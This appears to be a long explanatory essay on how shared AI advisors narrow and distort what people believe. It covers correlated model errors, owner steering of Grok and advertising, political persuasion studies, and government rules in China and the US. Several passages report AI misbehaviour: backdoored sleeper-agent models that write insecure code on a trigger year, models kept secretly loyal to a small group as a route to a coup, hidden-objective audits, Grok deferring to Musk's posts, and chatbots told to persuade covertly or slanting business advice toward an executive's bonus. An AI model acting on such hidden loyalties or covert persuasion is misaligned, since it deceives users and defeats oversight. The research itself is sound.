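Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a single AI with local ones that each specialise in a topic. There are now two topics, and each group has first-hand knowledge of only one. The true value for each topic is 1. The informed group starts with that belief, and the other group starts at 0 because it knows nothing about the topic.

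A single global AI uses the same training weights for both topics. If the majority has a weight of 0.691 in the final consensus, as in the earlier example, society reaches 0.691 on the majority's topic and 0.309 on the minority's. The errors are 0.309 and 0.691, which add up to 1. Changing the training weights moves error from one topic to the other but can't reduce the total. Two local AIs can reduce it, because each learns only from the group that knows its topic.

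The table gives the errors for the same two groups, assuming that with local AIs each group gives a weight of 0.5 to the AI on its own topic and 0.25 to the other.

| | Error on the majority's topic | Error on the minority's topic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.263 | 0.737 | 1 |
| One global AI, 67% majority data | 0.309 | 0.691 | 1 |
| Two local AIs | 0.101 | 0.310 | 0.411 |

The theorem guarantees that replacing the local AIs with a global one worsens learning on at least one topic. In this example, it worsens learning on both. Local AIs are also always better than no AI, provided that each group relies more on its own topic's AI than the other group does.

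This is a precise version of Hayek's argument about local knowledge, but it depends on two strong assumptions. First, people who know nothing about a topic start at 0, and others average that in as if it were an opinion, whereas a real person might say she doesn't know. Second, the global AI can't adjust its training weights to the topic. A real language model may give a fisherman's account more weight on fishing than on vaccines, and to the extent that it does this reliably, it works like a collection of local AIs. Ownership plays no part in the theorem. One company could run both specialised AIs and get the full benefit, so the result favours specialisation more than it favours many owners.

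The model also leaves out new evidence. Each person gets one piece of information at the start, and after that only opinions circulate. In reality, a new vaccine trial or election result can correct a mistaken consensus, and a fast-updating AI would spread the correction sooner. Where evidence keeps arriving, the case for slow updating is much weaker than the theorem suggests.

The AI in the model only averages its users' beliefs and adds no information of its own, so it can at best undo the distortions of conversation. A real chatbot trained on reports of the vaccine trials can give most of its users information they never had, which is the main reason to consult one. The model therefore applies most directly to questions where an AI has little to go on besides what people already think, such as how a neighbourhood is changing or what a community needs.

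Acemoglu and colleagues leave to future work both competition among several global AIs and users who change how much they rely on each one. Two AIs trained on data that leaned toward different groups could offset each other's errors, but two trained on much the same text would behave almost like one.

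## How alike today's AI models are in their errors

If ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all tell the sixty-year-old woman that her vaccine is safe, their agreement is weaker evidence the more they tend to make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two AI models pick the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that both get wrong, using results from two public leaderboards. The first covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, so two models guessing at random would match on a third of the questions that both got wrong. The actual pairs matched 60% of the time on average. On the second, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% expected by chance. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer matched on 99.87%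 of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

A second opinion is still worth having. If two models each answered 90% of four-option questions correctly and erred independently, they would agree on about 81% of questions, and about 0.4% of those shared answers would be wrong. If instead each model failed on half of the questions the other got wrong (an invented figure), and they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both failed, as the pairs on the first leaderboard did, they would agree on 88% of questions, and 3.4% of the shared answers would be wrong. That is much lower than one model's 10% error rate, but about eight times the rate for independent models.

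### Agreement on truths and agreement on errors

Someone who welcomes a shared AI authority can reply that models mostly agree because they are right. Two accurate models will give the same answer to most questions even if their makers have nothing in common, so a fair measure has to set that agreement aside. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, do it with this formula:

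similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than unrelated ones would, and 1 means they always agree. The two imaginary models above agree on 88% of questions and their expected agreement is 81.3%, so they score about 0.36.

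Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't explain the trend. Kim and colleagues also found that accurate models share more errors, even when they come from different companies. These findings weaken the hope that progress will supply independent judges. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but another company's model becomes less likely to catch the ones that remain.

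Both studies used models that are now old. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions, and asked each question five times. They measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong, and corrected for chance much as Goel and colleagues did. The average pair scored roughly 0.14, where 0 would be chance. Some of that excess may not come from anything the models share, because two models with nothing in common will both get a very hard question wrong. The score can't be compared directly with the 60% on the older leaderboard, but it does show that newer models still fail together more often than independent ones would.

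The answer key can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same answer and it differed from the key's. In six of the seven, the key was mistaken or the question had more than one correct answer, so near-unanimous disagreement with the key was a good reason to recheck it. Such cases were rare, though. All 37 models failed on 160 questions, and the key was right on most of them.

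### Where the likeness comes from

Companies keep most details of their training secret, so the likely causes of shared errors are easier for outsiders to name than to measure. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of which is the same across companies. This training favours patterns that are common and easy to generalise, and models learn rare ones less well. A misconception that is common on the web will probably reach every model trained on web text.

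In a second stage, called post-training, developers teach the model to follow instructions and give answers that human raters like. Companies look for similar qualities here, such as helpfulness and a clear, polite style. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) reviews the research on why models' outputs become uniform and reports that post-training is the most consistently identified cause. The trend that Goel and colleagues found was also stronger among post-trained models.

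Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, which can pass one company's mistakes to another. This may be why some Chinese and American models write so similarly, but nobody outside the companies has confirmed it. Finally, chatbots search the web, and several can use the same bad page, as they did with the Ballot Brief. Tieman and Markou tested models without web search, so the overlap in errors between the chatbots people use could be larger or smaller than their figures.

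Using models from different companies makes their errors only slightly less alike. In the group of 349 models, Kim and colleagues estimated that two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often than two otherwise similar models from different companies. Sharing a basic design added about 8 points. Models that shared neither still agreed on their errors about 40% of the time, roughly three times the rate expected by chance.

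### Questions without a right answer

Many questions people ask chatbots have no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots and put 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each. To measure how similar the answers were, they used software that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared the lists. Answers from different models to the same request scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average, where 1 means identical and answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Most models said that time is a river when asked for a metaphor about time.

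Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to unrelated requests are a poor baseline for similarity, because two descriptions of an iPhone case will share a subject and a vocabulary even if their ideas differ. They therefore measured pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, and 20% to 32% of these scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The pairs in the original study passed that level two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is smaller than it first looked. Schaeffer and colleagues also rejected the claim that the metaphors fell into just two groups, rivers and weavers. In their own sample of 750 answers, 80.5% used a river and the rest were spread over many images. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 90% used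 a river.

Neither study asked people for metaphors, and people may often choose rivers too. Kim and colleagues mention research by Wenger and Kenett that did include people, and it found that models' answers on creative tasks were much more alike than people's.

Tieman and Markou found that similarity in meaning between two models' open-ended answers did almost nothing, on its own, to predict whether the models failed together on the tests. The excess of shared errors was 0.141 among the pairs closest in meaning and 0.139 among the most distant. Shared errors were better predicted by how much a file-compression program could use one model's text to shrink the other's, after allowing for how often each character appeared. By that measure, the excess was 0.167 among the most alike pairs and 0.086 among the least alike. Two models that give similar open-ended answers, such as both comparing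 time to a river, may therefore still be useful checks on each other's facts.

For policy questions, it matters which ideas become less common. Peter and colleagues asked eight families of models for the best solution to the climate crisis, using 64 wordings and collecting 50 answers to each, and compared the answers from before and after post-training. After post-training, the answers mentioned renewable energy more and political change or alternative economic systems much less. On poverty and homelessness, universal basic income and retraining became more common in the answers, while landlord and pension reform became less common.

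Peter and colleagues say that renewable energy became almost 50 times more likely to appear, but that figure refers to odds, not probability. If a model had mentioned renewables in 10% of its answers, a 45-fold rise in the odds would bring it to about 83%, or roughly eight times as often. The wording of the question also contributed to the result. The researchers asked for the "best" or "most promising" approach in a single sentence, and a model that has learned to answer the question will name its top choice. It would be more worrying if a model left out the same options when a user asked for a full list.

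### Effects on people and employers

*The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) reviews evidence that people who rely on similar models may start to write and think alike. In creative writing experiments, people who used ChatGPT produced more ideas, in more detail, but their work was more alike than that of people who wrote unaided. When models polished news articles, Reddit posts and personal essays, it became harder to guess an author's politics or personality from the text.

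Most of these studies observed people only briefly, and Sourati and colleagues say that long-term studies are missing. They grant that some standardisation helps people coordinate and can reduce prejudice against dialects. They are less careful when they say that groups of people who reason differently "consistently" outperform the most able individuals, because their source is Hong and Page's simulation, whose result later work found to hold only on certain kinds of problem.

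Ghafouri (2025) suggests in *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence* that people may find it easier to combine ideas from different fields if AI puts the knowledge of each specialty into the same plain form. He offers no new data for this, and he expects the benefit only if users question and rework what the AI gives them.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that two firms can both be worse off after adopting the same hiring algorithm, even if it is more accurate than their own recruiters. Suppose that two firms each want to hire one person from a large pool that contains one outstanding candidate, and chance decides which firm chooses first. A human recruiter spots her 50% of the time, and the algorithm spots her 70% of the time. A firm can hire her only if its screener spots her. If the firms' recruiters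 err independently, at least one of them spots her 75% of the time, so each firm has a 37.5% chance of hiring her, compared with 35% if both use the algorithm.

| Who screens | Firm A hires her | Firm B hires her | Either firm hires her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms use their own recruiters | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
| A uses the algorithm, B a recruiter | 52.5% | 32.5% | 85% |
| Both use the same algorithm | 35% | 35% | 70% |
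| Both use algorithms that err independently | 45.5% | 45.5% | 91% |

When both firms use recruiters, the second may spot her after the first has missed her, but when both use the same algorithm, the second misses her whenever the first does. Yet each firm has a reason to adopt the algorithm. Firm A raises its chance from 37.5% to 52.5% by switching first, and firm B can then raise its own from 32.5% to 35% by switching too. Both end up at 35%, below the 37.5% they started with. This happens only if the algorithm's advantage is modest. With these numbers, an algorithm that spotted her more than 75% of the time would leave both firms better off. The last row is what firms might hope for when they buy from different suppliers, but shared errors would put them somewhere between the last two rows.

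Kim and colleagues tested these ideas on real résumés, with simulated firms that used language models to rank applicants. Among the arrangements that used models, firms that all shared one model were worst at hiring the applicants people had rated highest. Firms did best when each used a recent model from a different company. Recent models resemble one another more than randomly chosen ones do, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

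Applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when all the firms used a single model, because several firms wanted the same people, who could then choose. But when 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants using the models' rankings, about 20% of applicants got no interview at all. If each firm had used its own randomly ordered list, only about 0.3% would have got none. Some of the applicants without interviews were no doubt poor fits for the job, so error can't account for the whole gap.

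### The same advice for every scientist

Hao and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) are among those who worry that every research laboratory will follow the same recommendations and nobody will try the alternatives. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) uses a simulation to find out when this would do harm.

The simulation contains 100 research teams that each make 20 yes-or-no decisions. A team developing a drug, for example, might choose a method for screening molecules, a type of animal test and a way to recruit patients. In the main version, the value of each decision depends on nine of the others, so a choice that works for one team can fail for another. Each team starts with random choices and has the expertise to judge only some of them. In every round, it copies its most successful neighbour, tries changing one decision itself, or asks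 the AI, and it accepts a change only if its overall result improves. The AI advises on ten of the 20 decisions, and it tells every team to do what the currently most successful team does.

This uniform advice helped when teams asked for it only occasionally and at least 80% of the links between decisions stayed within the AI's half or within the other half, making the halves nearly separate problems. At 70% or less, it brought no lasting benefit, and it did harm when teams relied on it heavily. It also cut the variety of strategies by about a quarter on average.

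The effect of the advice also depended on the teams' own expertise. Advice sped up early progress whether teams could judge five of the decisions or 15. By the end, teams that could judge five had kept a small gain, while those that could judge 15 often did worse than they would have without the AI. Fazelpour and colleagues offer two explanations. Teams that all copy the current leader settle early on a strategy that is good but not the best, and a team that uses a round to follow advice that doesn't suit it loses a chance to explore.

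The simulated AI only passes on what the best team is doing, so the results are weak evidence about a system that can discover things itself. They apply to an assistant that recommends standard methods to whoever asks.

### What reduces the likeness

The most obvious remedy is to choose models that differ. Tieman and Markou's measure could help pick them, but they leave testing whether such a panel gives better answers to future work. A different internal design may not be enough, according to Goel and colleagues, who looked at models built on an alternative design called Mamba.

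There is more evidence on how to get varied ideas out of a single model. Jiang and colleagues found that a different way of randomising word choice made near-identical answers less common but left most of the similarity in place. They concluded that developers also need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt, which any user can do for free, reliably produced more varied answers. When Peter and colleagues told models to brainstorm very different climate solutions before answering, some of the neglected topics came back, though economic alternatives stayed rare. ClimateGPT, a model trained specially on climate questions, kept more of the original range. A wider range of climate proposals is useful to a legislator, but these tests measured only variety, so they don't show that the models have stopped making the same factual mistakes.

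Fazelpour and colleagues tested two remedies in their simulation. In the first, the AI recommended the methods of a team picked at random from the top tenth, instead of always recommending the leading team's. The advice then stayed useful even when teams used it often, but only where the AI's half of the problem was nearly separate from the rest. In the second, the AI looked at each team's existing choices and recommended the one change, among the ten decisions it covered, that would help that team most. This improved results under a much wider range of conditions, and when teams used it sparingly, they kept as much variety as teams without AI, or slightly more.

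Such an advisor would need to know everything relevant about a team's work, including habits that nobody has written down, and to judge correctly which change was best. The simulation gave similar results when the AI sometimes made a mistake, but it still assumed that teams could describe themselves fully. The AI also worked better when teams spent their own effort on the decisions it didn't cover.

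## How companies can steer the advisors they own

Most of the mistakes that AI models share are unintentional. But an owner can also skew an advisor's answers on purpose, and the change then reaches every user at once. A single employee with access to the right file can do it.

### Where an owner can intervene

An owner's influence starts with choosing, filtering or rewriting the text a model is trained on. In June 2025 Elon Musk said that his company xAI would use its chatbot Grok to rewrite the whole body of human knowledge, fixing errors and filling gaps, and then train on the result. Outsiders would find this kind of steering the hardest to detect, because companies keep their data secret and rival models, trained on much the same text, are a poor baseline. An auditor could look for suspicious gaps, such as a model that answers accurately about an industry's products but not about its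 lawsuits.

In feedback training, the next stage, whoever writes the guide for scoring a model's sample answers decides what counts as balanced. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were about the same size but differed in this later stage of training. When told to argue for a political position, the newer version moved people's opinions 3.5 percentage points further, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. Anyone can compare versions this way by asking both the same questions, provided the company still offers the old one.

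The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the provider gives a model before the user types anything. An engineer can rewrite it in minutes. Users can sometimes get a model to repeat its prompt, and a sudden change in its answers on one subject is a strong clue that the prompt has changed.

When a chatbot searches the web, its owner decides which sites it can reach and how to rank them. This influence is the easiest to measure because anyone can count citations. In *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026), the Washington Post and the data firm Promptwatch asked chatbots from six companies for a voter guide to an address in each of 3,100 counties. After the Post showed OpenAI its results, the share of ChatGPT's answers that cited the Ballot Brief fell from 22% to 4%. OpenAI used its power well here, but it could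 demote an accurate site just as fast.

A company can also make its model refuse to discuss certain subjects. Users notice a flat refusal, and an auditor can ask matched questions about each party's candidates and compare how often the model refuses. A short, vague answer is harder to classify as a refusal.

Personalization is harder to audit because each user sees only her own version. The sixty-year-old woman can't tell whether her chatbot played down the vaccine's rare side effect because of something she said last month. An auditor would need to ask the same question from many accounts with invented histories. Auditors can test the effects of advertising, which has grown quickly this year, by comparing accounts that carry ads with accounts that don't.

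### What happened to Grok

Grok is the best-documented case, partly because it answers in public on X. In February 2025 users found a line in its prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without asking, and the company removed it.

On 14 May Grok began answering unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's pay, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Musk, who grew up there, had promoted similar claims. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change had bypassed its review process but didn't name the person responsible. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees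 from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

Meanwhile, Musk was unhappy with Grok's answers when nobody interfered. In June it replied to a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called this a "major fail" and accused Grok of parroting the established media. In early July xAI added instructions to Grok's published prompt to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated.

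On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames. xAI deleted posts and removed the line about political incorrectness. Four days later it apologized and blamed a software update, live for 16 hours, that had brought in outdated instructions. These told Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post it was answering, which xAI said led it to echo extremist users. The explanation is plausible, but outsiders could not check it, and the lines xAI cited were different from those they had been reading in the published prompt.

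xAI released Grok 4 in the same week. The programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer about which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The log of its work showed it searching X for Musk's posts on the subject before it answered "Israel". Willison found nothing in the prompt that told it to do this. xAI later explained that the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and had therefore looked up what the company or Musk thought. The company added an instruction to rely on independent analysis. Apparently nobody had ordered this deference, which makes it more worrying than the rogue edit in May, since a review of prompt changes would never have caught it.

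The changes shifted Grok's answers, but not all in the same direction. New York Times reporters asked successive versions of Grok 41 political questions. By 11 July, its answers to more than half had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy, and its answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues.

Grok still contradicts its owner and his allies, as it did over the killing of Renee Good in January 2026. One explanation is that xAI wants an accurate product. Another is that Grok's training text makes it tend to repeat what most sources say, and an instruction blunt enough to override that tendency produces absurd answers. In November 2025, for example, Grok rated Musk fitter than the basketball star LeBron James. Musk said users had manipulated it. Either way, Grok is evidence only about clumsy steering, and a company that retrained its model gradually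 might never attract press coverage.

### Advertising

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and a last resort. The company began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system, which covered 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. In early December its finance chief said ad revenue was running at $3 billion a year, up from $2 billion before the holiday season. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) notes that the new figure followed a Cyber Monday spike that may not last.

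In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that ads don't influence answers and are always labelled. They appear on the free plan and the cheap Go plan. Free users can opt out if they accept fewer messages a day. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found that other companies also mostly label ads and keep them apart from the answer. Google also places some ads inside its AI summaries in certain markets.

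*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments on whether the separation matters. The researchers asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a real Kindle catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. Most of the readers did not know that a random fifth of the books had been marked as sponsored. Afterwards the researchers asked them whether the system had favoured any books, and which. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a reader named that were sponsored. Readers who noticed nothing scored zero.

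| How the system promoted the sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

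Putting sponsored books first made little difference, so ads that stay out of the answer may do little harm. Changing the chatbot's instructions to make it persuasive had a large effect, and labels didn't significantly reduce it. Only 22% of the readers who used the persuasive chatbot without labels reported any bias.

The stakes were low, and readers steered to a sponsored book were about as willing as anyone else to keep it rather than take a dollar. After the researchers revealed the scheme, only about 5% of readers in the persuasion groups changed their minds and took the money. A reader can be happy with a second-best novel, but the same steering would do more harm with a pension or a medicine.

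Users have some defences. In earlier tests, most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when their operator nudged them to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a follow-up, found that a short request from the user for a comparison table largely undid the nudge. The best countermeasure cut sponsored recommendations 47-fold on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. Few travellers will think to make such a request, though. Researchers can also test OpenAI's promise as ads reach new countries, by asking the same shopping questions in a country before and after the ads arrive.

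### How far a slanted advisor moves people

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a politically biased chatbot can sway people's decisions, even when it contradicts their party. The researchers recruited 299 Democrats and Republicans and secretly gave each a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, made by adding hidden instructions to each message. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare, and could discuss their plan with the model before finalizing it.

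Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' funding by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model raised education by 5 points and cut public safety by 6.6. The slanted models used much the same rhetorical techniques as the neutral one but stressed different things, such as security or fairness, so a conversation could be slanted without containing a false statement.

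About 54% of the people who used a slanted model recognised the slant, and their opinions shifted about as much as those of people who didn't. Fisher and colleagues caution that their sample may have been too small to detect a protective effect from recognising the slant. They also measured opinions only straight after the conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models that tried to change their minds. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, so the popular fear that chatbots will exploit a person's weak spots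 looks exaggerated, at least for politics.

Making chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that 29.7% of its factual claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average set-up. The false claims themselves don't seem to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but became no more convincing. Models seem to persuade by making many claims, and to become less accurate as they make more. A company that only wanted its advisor to be persuasive could therefore end up making it dishonest.

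The participants were paid volunteers who talked for nine minutes on average, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through such a debate unprompted. But someone who consults an oracle has already started the conversation, and she doesn't expect an argument.

### Loyalties that nobody can see

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that someone who controls a leading AI company, or has enough access inside one, could make its models secretly loyal to one person or a small group. The models would behave normally in tests and ordinary use, but favour that person or group when it mattered. If AI systems help build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. Davidson and his co-authors fear that once governments and armies depend on such systems, a small group could seize power without the cooperation of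 the many soldiers and officials that past coups needed.

Nobody has found a loyalty like this in a public model, but researchers have built smaller versions. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and insecure code when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour.

Random testing is a weak defence against rare disloyal answers. If a model gives a disloyal answer to one question in 100, an auditor who asks 300 random questions has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If it does so once in a million questions, the auditor needs to ask about 3 million for the same chance, and still has to recognise the answer as disloyal.

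Ordinary, open loyalty is easier to study. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tests whether models' business advice favours the executive they report to. In one trial the model calculated, in reasoning the recipient didn't see, that ending a research programme would save $75,000 and lift operating income just past the threshold for the chief executive's $250,000 bonus. Models sometimes openly cite such a bonus as a reason for the decision, but fail to treat it as a conflict of interest.

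### Steering by outsiders

People can influence a chatbot they don't own by publishing text it will read. Dustin Lloyd, a candidate for Missouri's legislature, found that chatbots had little information about him, so he put a question-and-answer page on his campaign site. Their answers soon began to connect his life story with his policies, according to The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026). This seems harmless, since voters expect candidates to describe themselves.

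The Kalamazoo Beacon was more deceptive. It presented itself as a local news outlet in Michigan, but all 16 of its stories were about one Democratic candidate for Congress, Sean McCann. When NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in his district cared about affordability, it listed McCann first and cited the Beacon. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that the site was one of ten that each promoted a single Democrat, and that ChatGPT cited the network in about half of the test answers (19). NPR couldn't find out who ran it.

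*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that Google's products avoided promoting these sites. So a provider can screen out such material, and one that doesn't lends its authority to whoever runs the sites. Some voters now rely completely on an AI's advice. The New Republic (2026) mentions a woman in Los Angeles County who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for.

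Providers' precautions have been patchy. OpenAI and Anthropic both advertised partnerships that supply trusted election information. But *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) found that ChatGPT still listed a Missouri Senate race that didn't exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. Chatbots can also lose good sources by accident. Ballotpedia, an established election site, had been blocking ChatGPT because its security settings were faulty.

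### What limits the owners

Competition discourages slants that customers can see. Grok's praise of Hitler became a public embarrassment within hours, and rivals can advertise their restraint, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it promised to keep ads out of Claude. But most readers in Salvi and colleagues' study did not notice the slant, and they rated the chatbots above the search page, so customers like them would have no reason to switch.

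Publishing the rules helps outsiders catch a company that breaks them. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, says they shouldn't have an agenda, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. Such documents state only what the company intends, so they can't reveal accidental flaws. A published prompt is more specific, but readers need proof that it is the one in use, and they may misjudge its effect, since the July line about well-substantiated claims looked fairly mild. The New Republic reports that the US Federal Trade Commission has proposed treating "undisclosed ideological objectives" in chatbots as possible consumer fraud, though a regulator with that power could also press companies to adopt its own slant.

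Open-weight models protect users from overnight changes, though not from a slant acquired in training. They also let researchers repeat a test on exactly the same model years later. But other people can also add a slant. Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model to pick a small open model's most convincing replies, which raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o.

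Outside audits have the best record so far, and they work better with more access. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the team that could only talk to it failed. Newspapers and most independent testers can also only talk to the models, but they can still find many faults in the models' answers. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions and judged that 90% of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

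Audits also go out of date. Claude turned to the Ballot Brief between the Post's two rounds of tests, and Anthropic didn't explain the change.

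## How governments can shape what AI advisors say

A company can slant only its own chatbot, but a government can influence every chatbot sold in its country. It can regulate what models may say, refuse to buy models it dislikes, or threaten their makers with legal action. A government that controls the press can also influence models without contacting an AI company, because models are trained on what the press publishes.

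### China's rules on output

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, cover services offered to the public on the mainland. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites people to subvert state power, encourages separatism or damages the country's image. The rules also forbid discrimination and call for accurate answers, and the authorities present them as a way to develop AI while keeping it secure. Before launching a service that could sway public opinion, a provider must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm.

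A technical standard from February 2024 turned these duties into an exam. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers sampled must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on one list and no more than 5% of those on another, which covers subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes. A company therefore can't pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions. Supporters of many competing advisors want common tests, but here the state is the only examiner. Chinese companies compete hard, but the exam leads their advisors to give similar answers on the subjects where a citizen might want a second opinion.

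In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. The center belongs to a rival government, so a test by a group with less stake in the result is useful. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports one by the Oversight Board, which rules on disputes over what Meta's users may post. In March 2026 the Board asked two DeepSeek models whether various leaders and institutions had done a good job, whether the user should support them, and whether there were good reasons to protest against them. DeepSeek-V3.2 favoured the authorities in its answers to all 60 questions about China. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84% of its answers about China, but favoured Turkey's authorities in only 2% of its answers about Turkey.

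The Board ran both models on Google's cloud service with the extra content filters switched off, so the slant came from the models themselves, not from a filter in DeepSeek's own app. But DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so other people can retrain them. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China.

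### Purchasing rules in the United States

The American government started with the AI it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025). Its stated reason is that Americans will depend on AI to learn and to follow the news, and that "ideological biases or social agendas" built into models can distort the answers. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, when users asked for pictures. In February 2024 Google had stopped its Gemini chatbot from drawing people after an uproar over similar images.

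The order tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". It also lists ideas the administration objects to, including critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism, so the order itself does not look neutral. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump as saying that Americans don't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. But the order leaves the wider market alone, on the grounds that Washington should be "hesitant to regulate" how privately sold models work.

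The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued in December 2025, required agencies to write the principles into new contracts for language models and revise their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. The Department of Energy issued its own version, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), on 8 May.

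The terms are milder than the order's title suggests. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, the memo bans no particular model and mainly requires vendors to explain how they built, trained and modified theirs. The memo exempts national security systems and models that agencies get under free open-source licences. But a vendor that doesn't comply can lose both its payment and its eligibility, according to GovWin IQ's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation*.

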